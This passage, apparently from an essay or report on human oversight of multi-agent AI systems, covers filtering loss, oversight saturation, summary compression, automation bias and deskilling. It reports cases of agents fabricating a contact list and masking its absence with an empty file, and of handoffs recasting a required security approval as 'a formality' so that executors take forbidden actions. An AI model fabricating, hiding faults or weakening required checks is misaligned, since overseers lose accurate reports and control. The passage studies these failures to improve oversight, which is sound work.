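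This reply seems right about the quantity of work. The example shows that a few layers of selection can reduce an impossible load to a manageable one. But selection works only if the agents recognise an exception when they meet one. In Garicano's model, a worker who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help.

Language-model agents are less dependable in this respect. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, says that language models are prone to making up answers and often misstate their confidence. It also cites a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

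In one of their cases, an exception went unreported even though every agent had run into it. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event together when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent found nothing, but instead of reporting that the list was missing, it created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list was real, and the group spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. These agents were peers, not layers of a hierarchy, but management by exception would fail in the same way if a subagent created an empty file when it should have reported a problem.

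### What the layers fail to pass on

The price of management by exception is filtering loss, since any layer may fail to escalate a fault. Suppose that each of the four reporting layers in the example passes on a real fault with a probability of 0.9. (This is an assumption, not a measurement.) If the layers err independently of each other, the probability that a fault reaches the principal is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

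If each of four layers passes on 90% of the faults it receives, about a third of the faults never reach the top. For 90% to reach the top, each layer would have to pass on more than 97%.

The layers' errors may well not be independent. For example, each of the four layers might overlook ten faults out of 100 if it saw them all. If all four overlook the same ten, 90 faults reach the principal, but if each overlooks a different ten, only 60 do. Without knowing how the layers' errors are related, we can say only that the probability of a fault reaching the principal is between 0.6 and 0.9.

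Agents in a tree often run on the same model and so share blind spots, which Reid and colleagues list among their risk factors. In this case, shared blind spots raise the chance that a fault gets reported all the way up to the principal, moving it towards 0.9. But the layers then miss the same kinds of fault every time, and the principal may never learn that those faults exist. Using a different model for each layer would make the layers' errors more independent, which lowers the chance of the principal hearing about a fault when every layer in turn has to pass it up. Different models would help a great deal if every layer could see the fault and alert the principal directly. Four independent layers would then all miss it only once in 10,000 times, though the principal would also receive the false alarms from all four.

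Permission requests in Claude Code already go directly to the principal, so they avoid the losses at the layers in between, but there can still be too many for one person to answer. If each of the 625 workers sent one request an hour, the principal would need more than five hours to answer each hour's requests at 30 seconds apiece.

Filtering loss is also hard to detect from the top. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, there are 12.5 faults an hour. With independent layers, about eight of these are among the 20 items that reach the principal. The other four or so are among the 12,480 items that no one escalated. A principal who sampled those at random, at 30 seconds each, would need about 24 hours to come across one, even if they recognised it immediately. The 20 escalated items, however, contain eight real faults, so the filter could easily seem to be working very well.

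The principal can miss faults too. At six minutes an item, they can review only ten of the 20, and ten chosen at random would contain about a third of all the faults. Spending three minutes on each of the 20 would be better only if a three-minute review catches more than half as many faults per item as a six-minute one. Compression loss makes faults harder to find at either speed, because the items may lack the detail that would reveal them.

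### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues call it *oversight saturation* when agents act faster and at a greater scale than the people overseeing them can keep up with, and each additional agent adds to the load. They expect reviewers to keep approving work but stop really examining it, as they come to trust the output, tire of repeated requests and approve by reflex. Even a diligent reviewer's attention tends to fall over a long session.

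A principal can become saturated well before any particular failure gets through. In the example, a principal who spends six minutes on each item has a growing queue, which is at least a visible sign that something is wrong. One who spends 30 seconds on each item clears the queue in ten minutes, and so looks like the better supervisor from the outside.

This is why Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum review load in advance, per person, per level of risk and per period of time. They suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they override the agents. They would also measure the catch rate by inserting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers. Their report is a framework for thinking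 about these risks and doesn't measure how common saturation is.

Under such a limit, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each item and is busy 70% of the time can handle seven items an hour. The organisation would need three reviewers for this one tree of 625 workers, or would have to run the agents at about a third of their speed.

Human oversight already seems to be a large part of what some agents cost to run. McKinsey, the consulting firm, found that it made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, while tokens made up 20–25%. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites these figures in a Business Times opinion article, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. They cover only one kind of agent, and Pan warns that they will differ between workflows. He doesn't explain how McKinsey arrived at them.

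If the estimate is roughly right for this agent, halving the price of tokens would reduce its variable costs by 10–13%, while halving the cost of oversight would reduce them by 35–38%. Pan advises saving money by reviewing selectively. A bank, for example, would have a person check a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient, but not an agent assembling documents within narrow permissions. The bank could make the same saving by having its reviewers spend half as long on every case, but unless it measured their catch rate, it wouldn't know how many more faults they missed.

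## What reports lose as they are summarised up the layers

A finding that does reach the principal usually arrives without the evidence for it. Organisation theorists call this *uncertainty absorption*, a term March and Simon discuss in *Organizations* (1993; first published 1958). Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on only the inference. The recipient can't easily tell how strong the evidence was, and may treat the inference as a fact and build on it.

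In the web shop example, a verifier that tested a suspected flaw and one that gave up after three files might both report "false alarm". Once the reviewer has counted both among its "five false alarms", nobody above it can tell which verifier tested the flaw, which is a compression loss rather than a filtering loss.

Management and working engineers in the space shuttle programme held very different beliefs about the same risk. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000,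 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman suggested that NASA may have wanted to reassure the government to protect its funding, or that the managers may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they were barely communicating with their own engineers. Only the second explanation resembles uncertainty absorption, and the case doesn't trace how an estimate changed from one layer to the next. It does show that the people at the top can be wrong by a factor of a thousand even when others in the same organisation know better.

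### What a summary of a summary cannot recover

Information theory has a precise version of the idea that lost detail stays lost. Let $X$ be something the principal needs to know, such as whether a suspected weakness is dangerous. Let $R$ be the verifier's record, $S_1$ the reviewer's summary of that record, and $S_2$ the root agent's summary, written from $S_1$ alone. The *mutual information* $I(X;R)$ measures how much the record reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. The *data-processing inequality* then states that

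$$I(X;S_2) \le I(X;S_1) \le I(X;R)$$

In plain words, rewriting a text can't add information about the original that the text no longer contains.

Suppose each suspected weakness is equally likely to be real, harmless, or harmless only while a certain setting stays on. Finding out which it is removes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. A reviewer that reports only "real" or "false alarm" passes on about 0.92 bits, because "false alarm" covers both harmless cases. The root agent's summary can't contain more than those 0.92 bits about the weakness, however carefully the agent writes it.

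The inequality holds only if the root agent has no other source of information. If it opens the verifier's record or reruns the test, it can learn more than the reviewer reported, and so can the principal.

The inequality also doesn't show that the lost information mattered. In the example, the missing 0.67 bits matter if an administrator might switch the setting off, but not if the shop's software no longer has that setting. A summary is *sufficient* for a question if it preserves everything the record contains about that question. A summary that is sufficient for "Is it safe to open the shop today?" can be useless for "Which settings must we leave alone?"

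*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) includes one task where short reports lose nothing and another where they lose a lot. In both, agents hold separate pieces of information and report only probabilities, which a formula then combines. When the agents monitored a machine, each with its own independent reading, the combined reports gave exactly the right probabilities for all 32 possible patterns of readings. When they had to judge whether things were compatible, the combined reports gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the underlying specifications to a language model gave the right answer in all 60. Two of the three models had reported their own probabilities without error, so for them the problem was the format of the reports.

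Suppose one agent sees only a plug and another sees only a socket. If round and square plugs and sockets are equally common, each agent can honestly report a 50% chance that the two fit. Nobody could work out from those two numbers whether they do, unless the agents also reported the shapes they saw.

Security findings can combine in a similar way. One reviewer of the web shop may find that the login page reveals which email addresses have accounts, and another that the shop allows unlimited password guesses. Each may rate their finding a low risk. An attacker could use the first flaw to find accounts and the second to break into them, so the combined risk is higher than a summary listing two low risks would suggest.

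### Eight lives and a 300-character note

In real work, it is hard to measure what a summary leaves out, because nobody can list everything its writer had learned. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by using 56 small text-based worlds, each with hidden rules that amount to five to eight facts. An agent has to work out the rules by experimenting.

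In one of these worlds, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, but none of the rules. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move since starting it. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. Reaching the goal takes four completed operations.

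Each attempt, or "life", earns a score from zero to five. The next life has the same rules but a different layout and different starting values, so knowing the rules still helps but repeating the same moves does not. For each world, a designer's note of at most 300 characters contains all the rules. With that note, the weakest model Liu tested reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without a note.

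Liu compared two ways of learning over eight lives. In one, a single agent played all eight and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each wrote its successor a note of up to 300 characters, based on the note it had inherited and the life it had played.

All six models learned less in the chain. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, averaged 4.57 points in lives five to eight when it kept its history, 4.12 in the chain, and 2.21 without any information from earlier lives. So about 19% of what it gained from its history was lost in the notes. The other five models lost between 26% and 48%. For four of the six models, the last agent in a chain of eight did about as well as a single agent did in its fourth life.

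The chain could be worse because the agent keeps changing, because the notes are short, or because each note builds on the previous one. Liu ran two more versions of the chain to separate these causes. The table shows the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its chain had lost the most.

| Who plays | What the player receives | What the note is based on | Average score, lives 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
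| Eight agents | 300-character note | Previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Eight agents | 300-character note | Full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Eight agents | Full record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| One agent | Its own history | No note | 4.24 |

New agents with the full record did as well as the agent that had played every life, so changing the agent did not lower the score. Fitting everything into 300 characters lowered it by about 0.8 points. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the note before it. When the writers could consult the full record, the chain recovered 1.82 points, or 70% of the loss, with notes no longer than before. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82% on its own ten worst worlds. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, recovered only 40%, apparently because it was also worse at summarising a full record.

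Liu picked these worlds for their large losses, some of which were probably bad luck and would have shrunk in a second run anyway. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or about 61%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the choice of worlds, but the 70% figure may be a little high.

Asking for better notes made little difference. On the same ten worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 when Liu told it to revise the inherited note and 1.57 when it had to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Longer notes helped much more. The ordinary chain scored 3.83 with 1,500-character notes, which Liu thinks is because a longer note has room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

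The contents of the notes support this explanation. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. When a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. The chain was bad at reaching new conclusions because some rules become clear only when an agent can compare several lives. An agent that has played just one doesn't know which details will matter, so it leaves out those its successor would need to compare with its own experience.

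If this is right, there should be no loss where one life is enough to understand the world, and Liu found roughly this. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 points on worlds it could solve within two lives and 1.01 on worlds that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. The losses of stronger models came in harder worlds. A better model may therefore report reliably on work that is easy for it and still lose a lot on difficult work, where the principal is most likely to need help.

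Liu's chain runs through time, whereas reports in an agent hierarchy go up through layers. A parent agent usually has several reports to compare, which could help it spot a pattern, but it also has to condense them into one. Its reports are normally longer than 300 characters and pass through fewer than eight layers. Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in real work such as software engineering, and it would be unwise to apply the percentages to a hierarchy.

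The mechanism could still carry over. One subagent in the web shop might notice an unexplained delay at login, while another finds a payment that appears twice in the log. If neither can explain what it saw, each is likely to leave it out of a short report, and the root agent can't connect the two. Liu's experiment also resembles a long job in which the root agent's software writes each new summary of the conversation partly from the last one.

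### From a requirement to a formality

In Liu's chains, much of the lost information was about rules that no agent had worked out yet. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to a finding that an agent has already got right. They looked at *blockers*, conditions that forbid an action until someone has resolved them. They describe a blocker by four fields:

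- the stop status, meaning that the action must not go ahead for now;
- the unresolved prerequisite, such as a missing approval;
- the person or role with the authority to resolve it;
- a fallback, meaning something the agent may do instead.

In the main example, the task is to send an outside vendor a redacted summary before a deadline. The summary contains non-public details of the company's controls, and company policy requires a security review before anyone shares it externally. The reviewing agent correctly finds that the approval is missing and should be requested. The handoff to the next agent describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after" and as no reason to miss the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

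Of the four fields, this handoff preserved only the prerequisite. It replaced the stop with permission to go ahead and the fallback with an instruction to send the summary, and it omitted who would complete the approval. Someone checking the handoff for omissions might well pass it, because it mentions the missing approval. But it leaves out the consequence, that nobody may send anything until the approval arrives.

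Sun and colleagues' main experiment ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with the full information correctly identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff, and an "executor" that couldn't see the full policy chose an action. They varied how the handoff came about and counted a blocker as "deactivated" if the handoff no longer made the action conditional on resolving it. The table gives some results.

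| How the blocker reached the executor | Blocker deactivated | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, with its structure kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Compression over several steps did the most damage, deactivating the blocker in 70 of 72 handoffs. However, one model wrote all the stages in a single response, so this was not a real chain of agents. The executor still avoided the forbidden action in about two thirds of these episodes, so a supervisor who checked only outcomes would have missed most of the damaged handoffs.

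Sun and colleagues tested whether the missing fields were responsible by running each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor set-ups. Without repairs, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of the runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2%. After they restored all four fields, it recognised the blocker in 99.2% and never chose the forbidden action.

The stop status seems to be the most important of the four. When Sun and colleagues restored everything else, the executor recognised the blocker in only 40.6% of runs, though it chose the forbidden action in just 7%. In a separate comparison, adding only the stop status cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite cut it to 73.4%. Mentioning that an approval is missing evidently does little unless the report also states that the action must wait for it.

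Both the damage and the benefit of the repair would probably be somewhat smaller outside this experiment. The executor was instructed to treat an explicit blocker as binding but to proceed despite a caveat, so a change of wording was bound to have a strong effect. The full repair also replaced the recommended action with the permitted fallback, which more or less gave the executor the answer. Several conditions deliberately put pressure on the writer, so the percentages don't measure how often agents weaken requirements in ordinary use.

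Across all conditions, one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. GPT-5.4 mini never did, although it too deactivated blockers in 22.7% of episodes. All the tasks were synthetic, with a fixed list of possible actions.

For a principal, the biggest limitation is that a model, not a person, read these handoffs. A person who reads that a security approval is "a formality" might become suspicious and ask who decided that, or might be glad to hear it if they are hurrying to meet the same deadline. Sun and colleagues' results can't show which reaction is more common.

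### A lost field name on the way down

Information also gets lost when an orchestrator tells its subagents what to do, and the principal then receives a report on work that started from an incomplete brief. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure one small part of this loss. It tests whether language models can build AI agents for business tasks. In the paper's own software for running the benchmark, an orchestrator finds out what the customer needs, then delegates the programming to a subagent that sees only the orchestrator's written instructions.

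In some tasks, documents arrive in a data field called "file_data". The orchestrator's instructions include this name, but the subagent receives it only if the orchestrator passes it on. The loss is easy to detect by checking whether the finished code contains the name.

Srivastava and colleagues checked 292 builds and found that the name of an attached document was lost between orchestrator and subagent in 29 of them (9.9%). Only three tasks had attached documents, and they accounted for 126 of the builds, so the rate where this loss could occur was 23%. Both figures are lower limits on how often context is lost, because they don't cover the customer's answers, domain rules and other context that an orchestrator can also fail to pass on.

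In one build, the agent was supposed to check contracts for policy breaches. The orchestrator told the subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed several plausible field names, all wrong, and built a contract reviewer that never read the attached contract. It still scored 0.37 in the evaluation. On this task, builds that had lost the field name averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others.

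The loss depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight of 18. The loss also depended on the design. Srivastava and colleagues also tested three of the models in their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. All three read the attachments there, because the agent that wrote the code could read the specification itself.

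This loss happens in a single step from one agent to another, so it doesn't indicate what several layers would do to a brief. The rate does come from real software whose designers weren't trying to provoke the error. Sun and colleagues' much higher rates come from handoffs written under conditions they chose in order to weaken a requirement.

### When the short version works better

A longer report isn't always better for the reader. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares an agent that carries its whole history through a long task with a series of agents that hand over notes. The single agent has all the information, but it makes more mistakes as its context fills up. The series of agents avoids most of those mistakes but makes others because a note leaves something out. These extra errors are the *handoff tax*.

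In the simplest version of their model, agents hand over after every step. Each step adds $k$ tokens of text, each token in the context adds $\lambda$ to the risk of error at a step, a note has $s$ tokens, and each handoff costs $h$. (Strictly, these are logarithmic measures of failure, but for small error rates they are nearly the same as probabilities.) The series of agents does better once the number of steps exceeds

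$$\frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with steps of 400 tokens, notes of 300 tokens, $\lambda = 0.000005$ and $h = 0.02$. These values give a threshold of 21.5 steps, so a single agent would be better for up to 21 steps and a series of agents from 22 onwards. If the agent's accuracy didn't depend on how much it had to read, handing over would never be better.

They then tested the idea on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to track an account balance through a long list of transactions. After 12 transactions, the model did the next five either with its whole conversation in view or from a note alone. It got 5.2% of the steps wrong with the whole conversation, and 3.2%, 2.0% and 1.8% wrong with notes of three lengths. The longest notes led to the fewest errors.

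The advantage persisted on longer tasks. After 20 transactions, a series of agents that each handled five had the final balance right in 64% of cases, compared with 49% for a single agent. After 100 transactions, the figures were 10% and 0%. Anchan and Sen also estimated the handoff tax separately from the benefit of having less to read, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

These results don't contradict the data-processing inequality, which limits how much information is available, not how much a particular reader will find in a long text. The full conversation contained everything in the notes, so an ideal reader would have done at least as well with it.

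The notes probably worked so well because Anchan and Sen knew exactly what the next agent would need. Some transactions cancelled or released an earlier one, which was never more than 12 steps back. Their instructions asked for the balance, every amount on hold, and the number and amount of each of the last 12 transactions, so a note that followed them contained nearly everything the next agent needed. But Liu's agents had to write their notes before anyone had told them which facts would matter.

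An agent hierarchy involves both situations. A developer who already worries about settings can require every report of a false alarm to list the settings it depends on. That won't help with the unexplained delay at login, which fits no category the developer thought of beforehand. Anchan and Sen tested one small model on one task, so their results don't show how much people gain from short reports. A person would probably prefer a good page of notes to Magentic-One's 7,230-word log, but only if the page contained what they needed.

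### Which losses the principal could notice

A principal who sees only the summary can notice that something was lost if the text has a visible gap or conflicts with something they already know. Both apply in the vendor example, where the handoff mentions an approval without naming anyone who will give it, and a principal who knows the company's policy would know that the approval isn't a formality.

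Sun and colleagues found that the same kind of outside check helped executors. When they left the 64 handoffs unchanged but asked the executor to check for authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The reader of a weakened report can therefore still make the right decision if something outside the report prompts them to check. But the sentence about the formality has to reach the principal, who will have nothing to question if the next layer writes only "Vendor summary sent before the deadline".

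The setting in the web shop is harder to catch. The summary gives no reasons for the "five false alarms", but nearly every short summary leaves out reasons. The developer could ask for the reasons behind all five, but doing this for 500 alarms would not be feasible.

The losses that Liu measured would be even harder to notice from the summary. A note with three correct rules looks complete to someone who doesn't know that there are six. Correct conclusions also make a report more convincing, so a summary in which everything is true may discourage the principal from asking what else the agents saw. It is just as hard to notice that two low risks are dangerous together, unless the summary describes them in enough detail and the principal has the expertise to connect them.

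A bad brief may not show in the summary. The subagent that built the contract reviewer could truthfully report that it had followed its instructions and the program ran. The principal would be more likely to discover the problem by giving the program a contract with an obvious breach than by reading any description of how it works.

Some errors are so large that the principal can spot them with a little arithmetic. Feynman could tell without the engineers' records that launching daily for 300 years with only one loss was implausible. But if management had put the risk at 1 in 1,000, the figure would have sounded reasonable despite being ten times lower than the engineers' estimate.

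## Automation bias and the loss of the skill to check

Even when a report contains a clue that something is wrong, the principal may not act on it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Suppose the root agent reports in its summary to the web shop's developer that all login tests pass, while the test log in the next window shows a failure. A developer who believes the summary and opens the shop shows automation bias.

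*Complacency* means monitoring a system too little. A complacent developer would not have had the log open, because the agents had never caused trouble.

Justified trust can look much like complacency from the outside. Someone who has tested a system and knows where it fails may be right to check it very rarely. If a principal approves 50 reports without opening any records, an observer can't tell from the number alone whether that is complacency or good judgement. It depends on whether the amount of checking fits the risk.

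### Eighty students and a fallible aid

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to notice a problem because the system didn't report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did simplified flight tasks on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

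Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and displayed what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one followed none.

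On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain what they did. Correcting people's beliefs about how accurate a system is may therefore not be enough to make them check it. The students who most felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka's group then tried several remedies on 144 other students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students they must verify every instruction made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Only explaining the two errors beforehand, and how to avoid them, helped. Students who had this training followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The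 awareness that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for might similarly help an overseer resist bad advice, but do little about faults the system doesn't report.

### Where attention goes

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention and they shifted it away from whatever the machine seemed to be handling. The principal of an agent hierarchy is normally in this situation, since people usually delegate so they can do something else.

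Inattention can also explain some commission errors. A person may skip the check, or may look at the instrument that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows. A log showing that the principal opened a subagent's record would therefore not be proof that they noticed anything in it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and training or instructions didn't prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment gives a little more reason for hope about commission errors, but even the students with the most effective training followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

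### The irony of automation

Better attention only helps a person who knows what a fault looks like. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation gradually takes this knowledge away. She wrote mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. She argued that operators can only do this well if they still run the process themselves.

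Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at running it. The operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Operators also develop knowledge of the process only by applying what they know and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have the same skills. Many developers who now supervise coding agents likewise learned their trade by writing code.

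Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A principal who receives a permission request from three layers down has had no such preparation.

She called monitoring the computer's decisions an "impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions in detail, only judge whether they seem acceptable. To allow detailed checking, the computer would have to use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control. An agent that works around a broken component without reporting it could hide the fault in the same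 way.

Making operators keep a log was a classic way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The last irony she described was that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the most spending on operator training. The aviation industry has learned to encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep up their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

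### Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without such software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

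That is a fall of about a fifth in a skill that consists largely of noticing things. But the procedures were not assigned at random, so the patients or the season could account for some of the difference. The plausible range is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI, then gave them a quiz without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who had used AI scored 17% lower and had not finished significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so weaker learners may have delegated more.

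*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result from a larger trial, in which some of the 211 participants were given an AI assistant. The assistant raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

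The trials suggest that whether people still do the thinking matters more than whether they use AI. This is a problem for the principal of an agent hierarchy, who by design delegates nearly everything. But both trials measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost an existing skill, and the participants were not supervising agents. Spatola (2026) addresses the ability to check more directly in an opinion article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. He writes that in his own research, people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors, but he gives no figures.

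### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) centres its argument about AI agents on Bainbridge's irony. Overseeing agents takes sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject. But agents produce text faster than anyone can review it and repeatedly ask for approval, so the overseer gets little chance to use these abilities. As the abilities weaken, the overseer approves more readily and finds the next fault harder to spot.

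Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents by signals such as completed tasks and user disapproval. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads fluently. If a developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval doesn't match correctness. They present the loop as a risk and don't offer evidence that it has occurred.

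Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a plan in progress. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that it won't happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that people need the abilities that are weakening in order to judge an explanation, which can itself be wrong. They want developers to build in points where users have to think before approving, and employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

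The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues presents no new data, and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task. They treat using and overseeing as one role because an agent's user is usually also its overseer. But the remedy depends on what causes the damage. If people lose skill because they stop doing the work themselves, a developer who writes code in the morning and reviews agents in the afternoon might keep most of that skill. If overseeing agents is itself harmful, practice would help less.

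### The plan as a stand-in for the work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how people oversee agents. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least once a week. Thirteen had been programming for seven years or more.

These developers put a lot of effort into preparing before an agent started. They wrote standing instructions, drafted plans with the agent and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent at work. To judge the finished result, several of them relied heavily on the plan, which they treated as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. This assumes that the agent kept to the plan and that a good plan means good code. One developer said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent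 did in between. Another, who wanted to move fast and found it impractical to follow every step, now settles the requirements, the technical design and a full plan first, then breaks the plan into tasks that a model "can blindly follow".

The second developer had learned from experience that an agent can make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. Giving the agent small, well-specified tasks is a sensible remedy, but rereading the plan won't show whether it worked. In the fruit fly case that Passi and Singh describe, a plan could have called for an average across all the flies, and the agent could still have used only one fly.

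*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrate their supervision in the planning stage. One of them called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". The developers kept the plan visible throughout the work because they didn't count on the agent to remember it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found three other shortcuts. Developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's explanations and summaries of its changes, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". This is close to what Bainbridge expected of a monitor who can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable.

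Even experienced developers found it hard to review code they hadn't written, and one described their understanding of it as "very surface level". *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar problem among 55 students. Immediately after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. On one task, however, the students without AI had also worked nearly twice as long, which may explain part of the difference.

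One developer, who worked on software that was part of a larger system, took no shortcuts and read and approved every line. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but they didn't measure how many faults each shortcut lets through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the tasks were small, and a longer task would give an agent more opportunity to depart from its plan.

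### From one agent to a tree

A root agent's summary should make automation bias more likely because it gives the principal a conclusion before they have formed their own view. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on *anchoring*, which found that people agree with an AI's decision more often when they see it before making up their own minds. The principal of a hierarchy is nearly always in this position, because the agents did the work while the principal was busy elsewhere.

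The evidence against the summary is also several layers down. Skitka's students had the correct instruments on the same screen and knew they were reliable, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. To check one of the "false alarms" in the web shop, the developer has to find the right verifier's record and read it. If people skip a check that takes one glance, they will probably be even more likely to skip one that takes half an hour. But the students were busy steering and had only about ten seconds to respond to a gauge, while the developer could take all afternoon.

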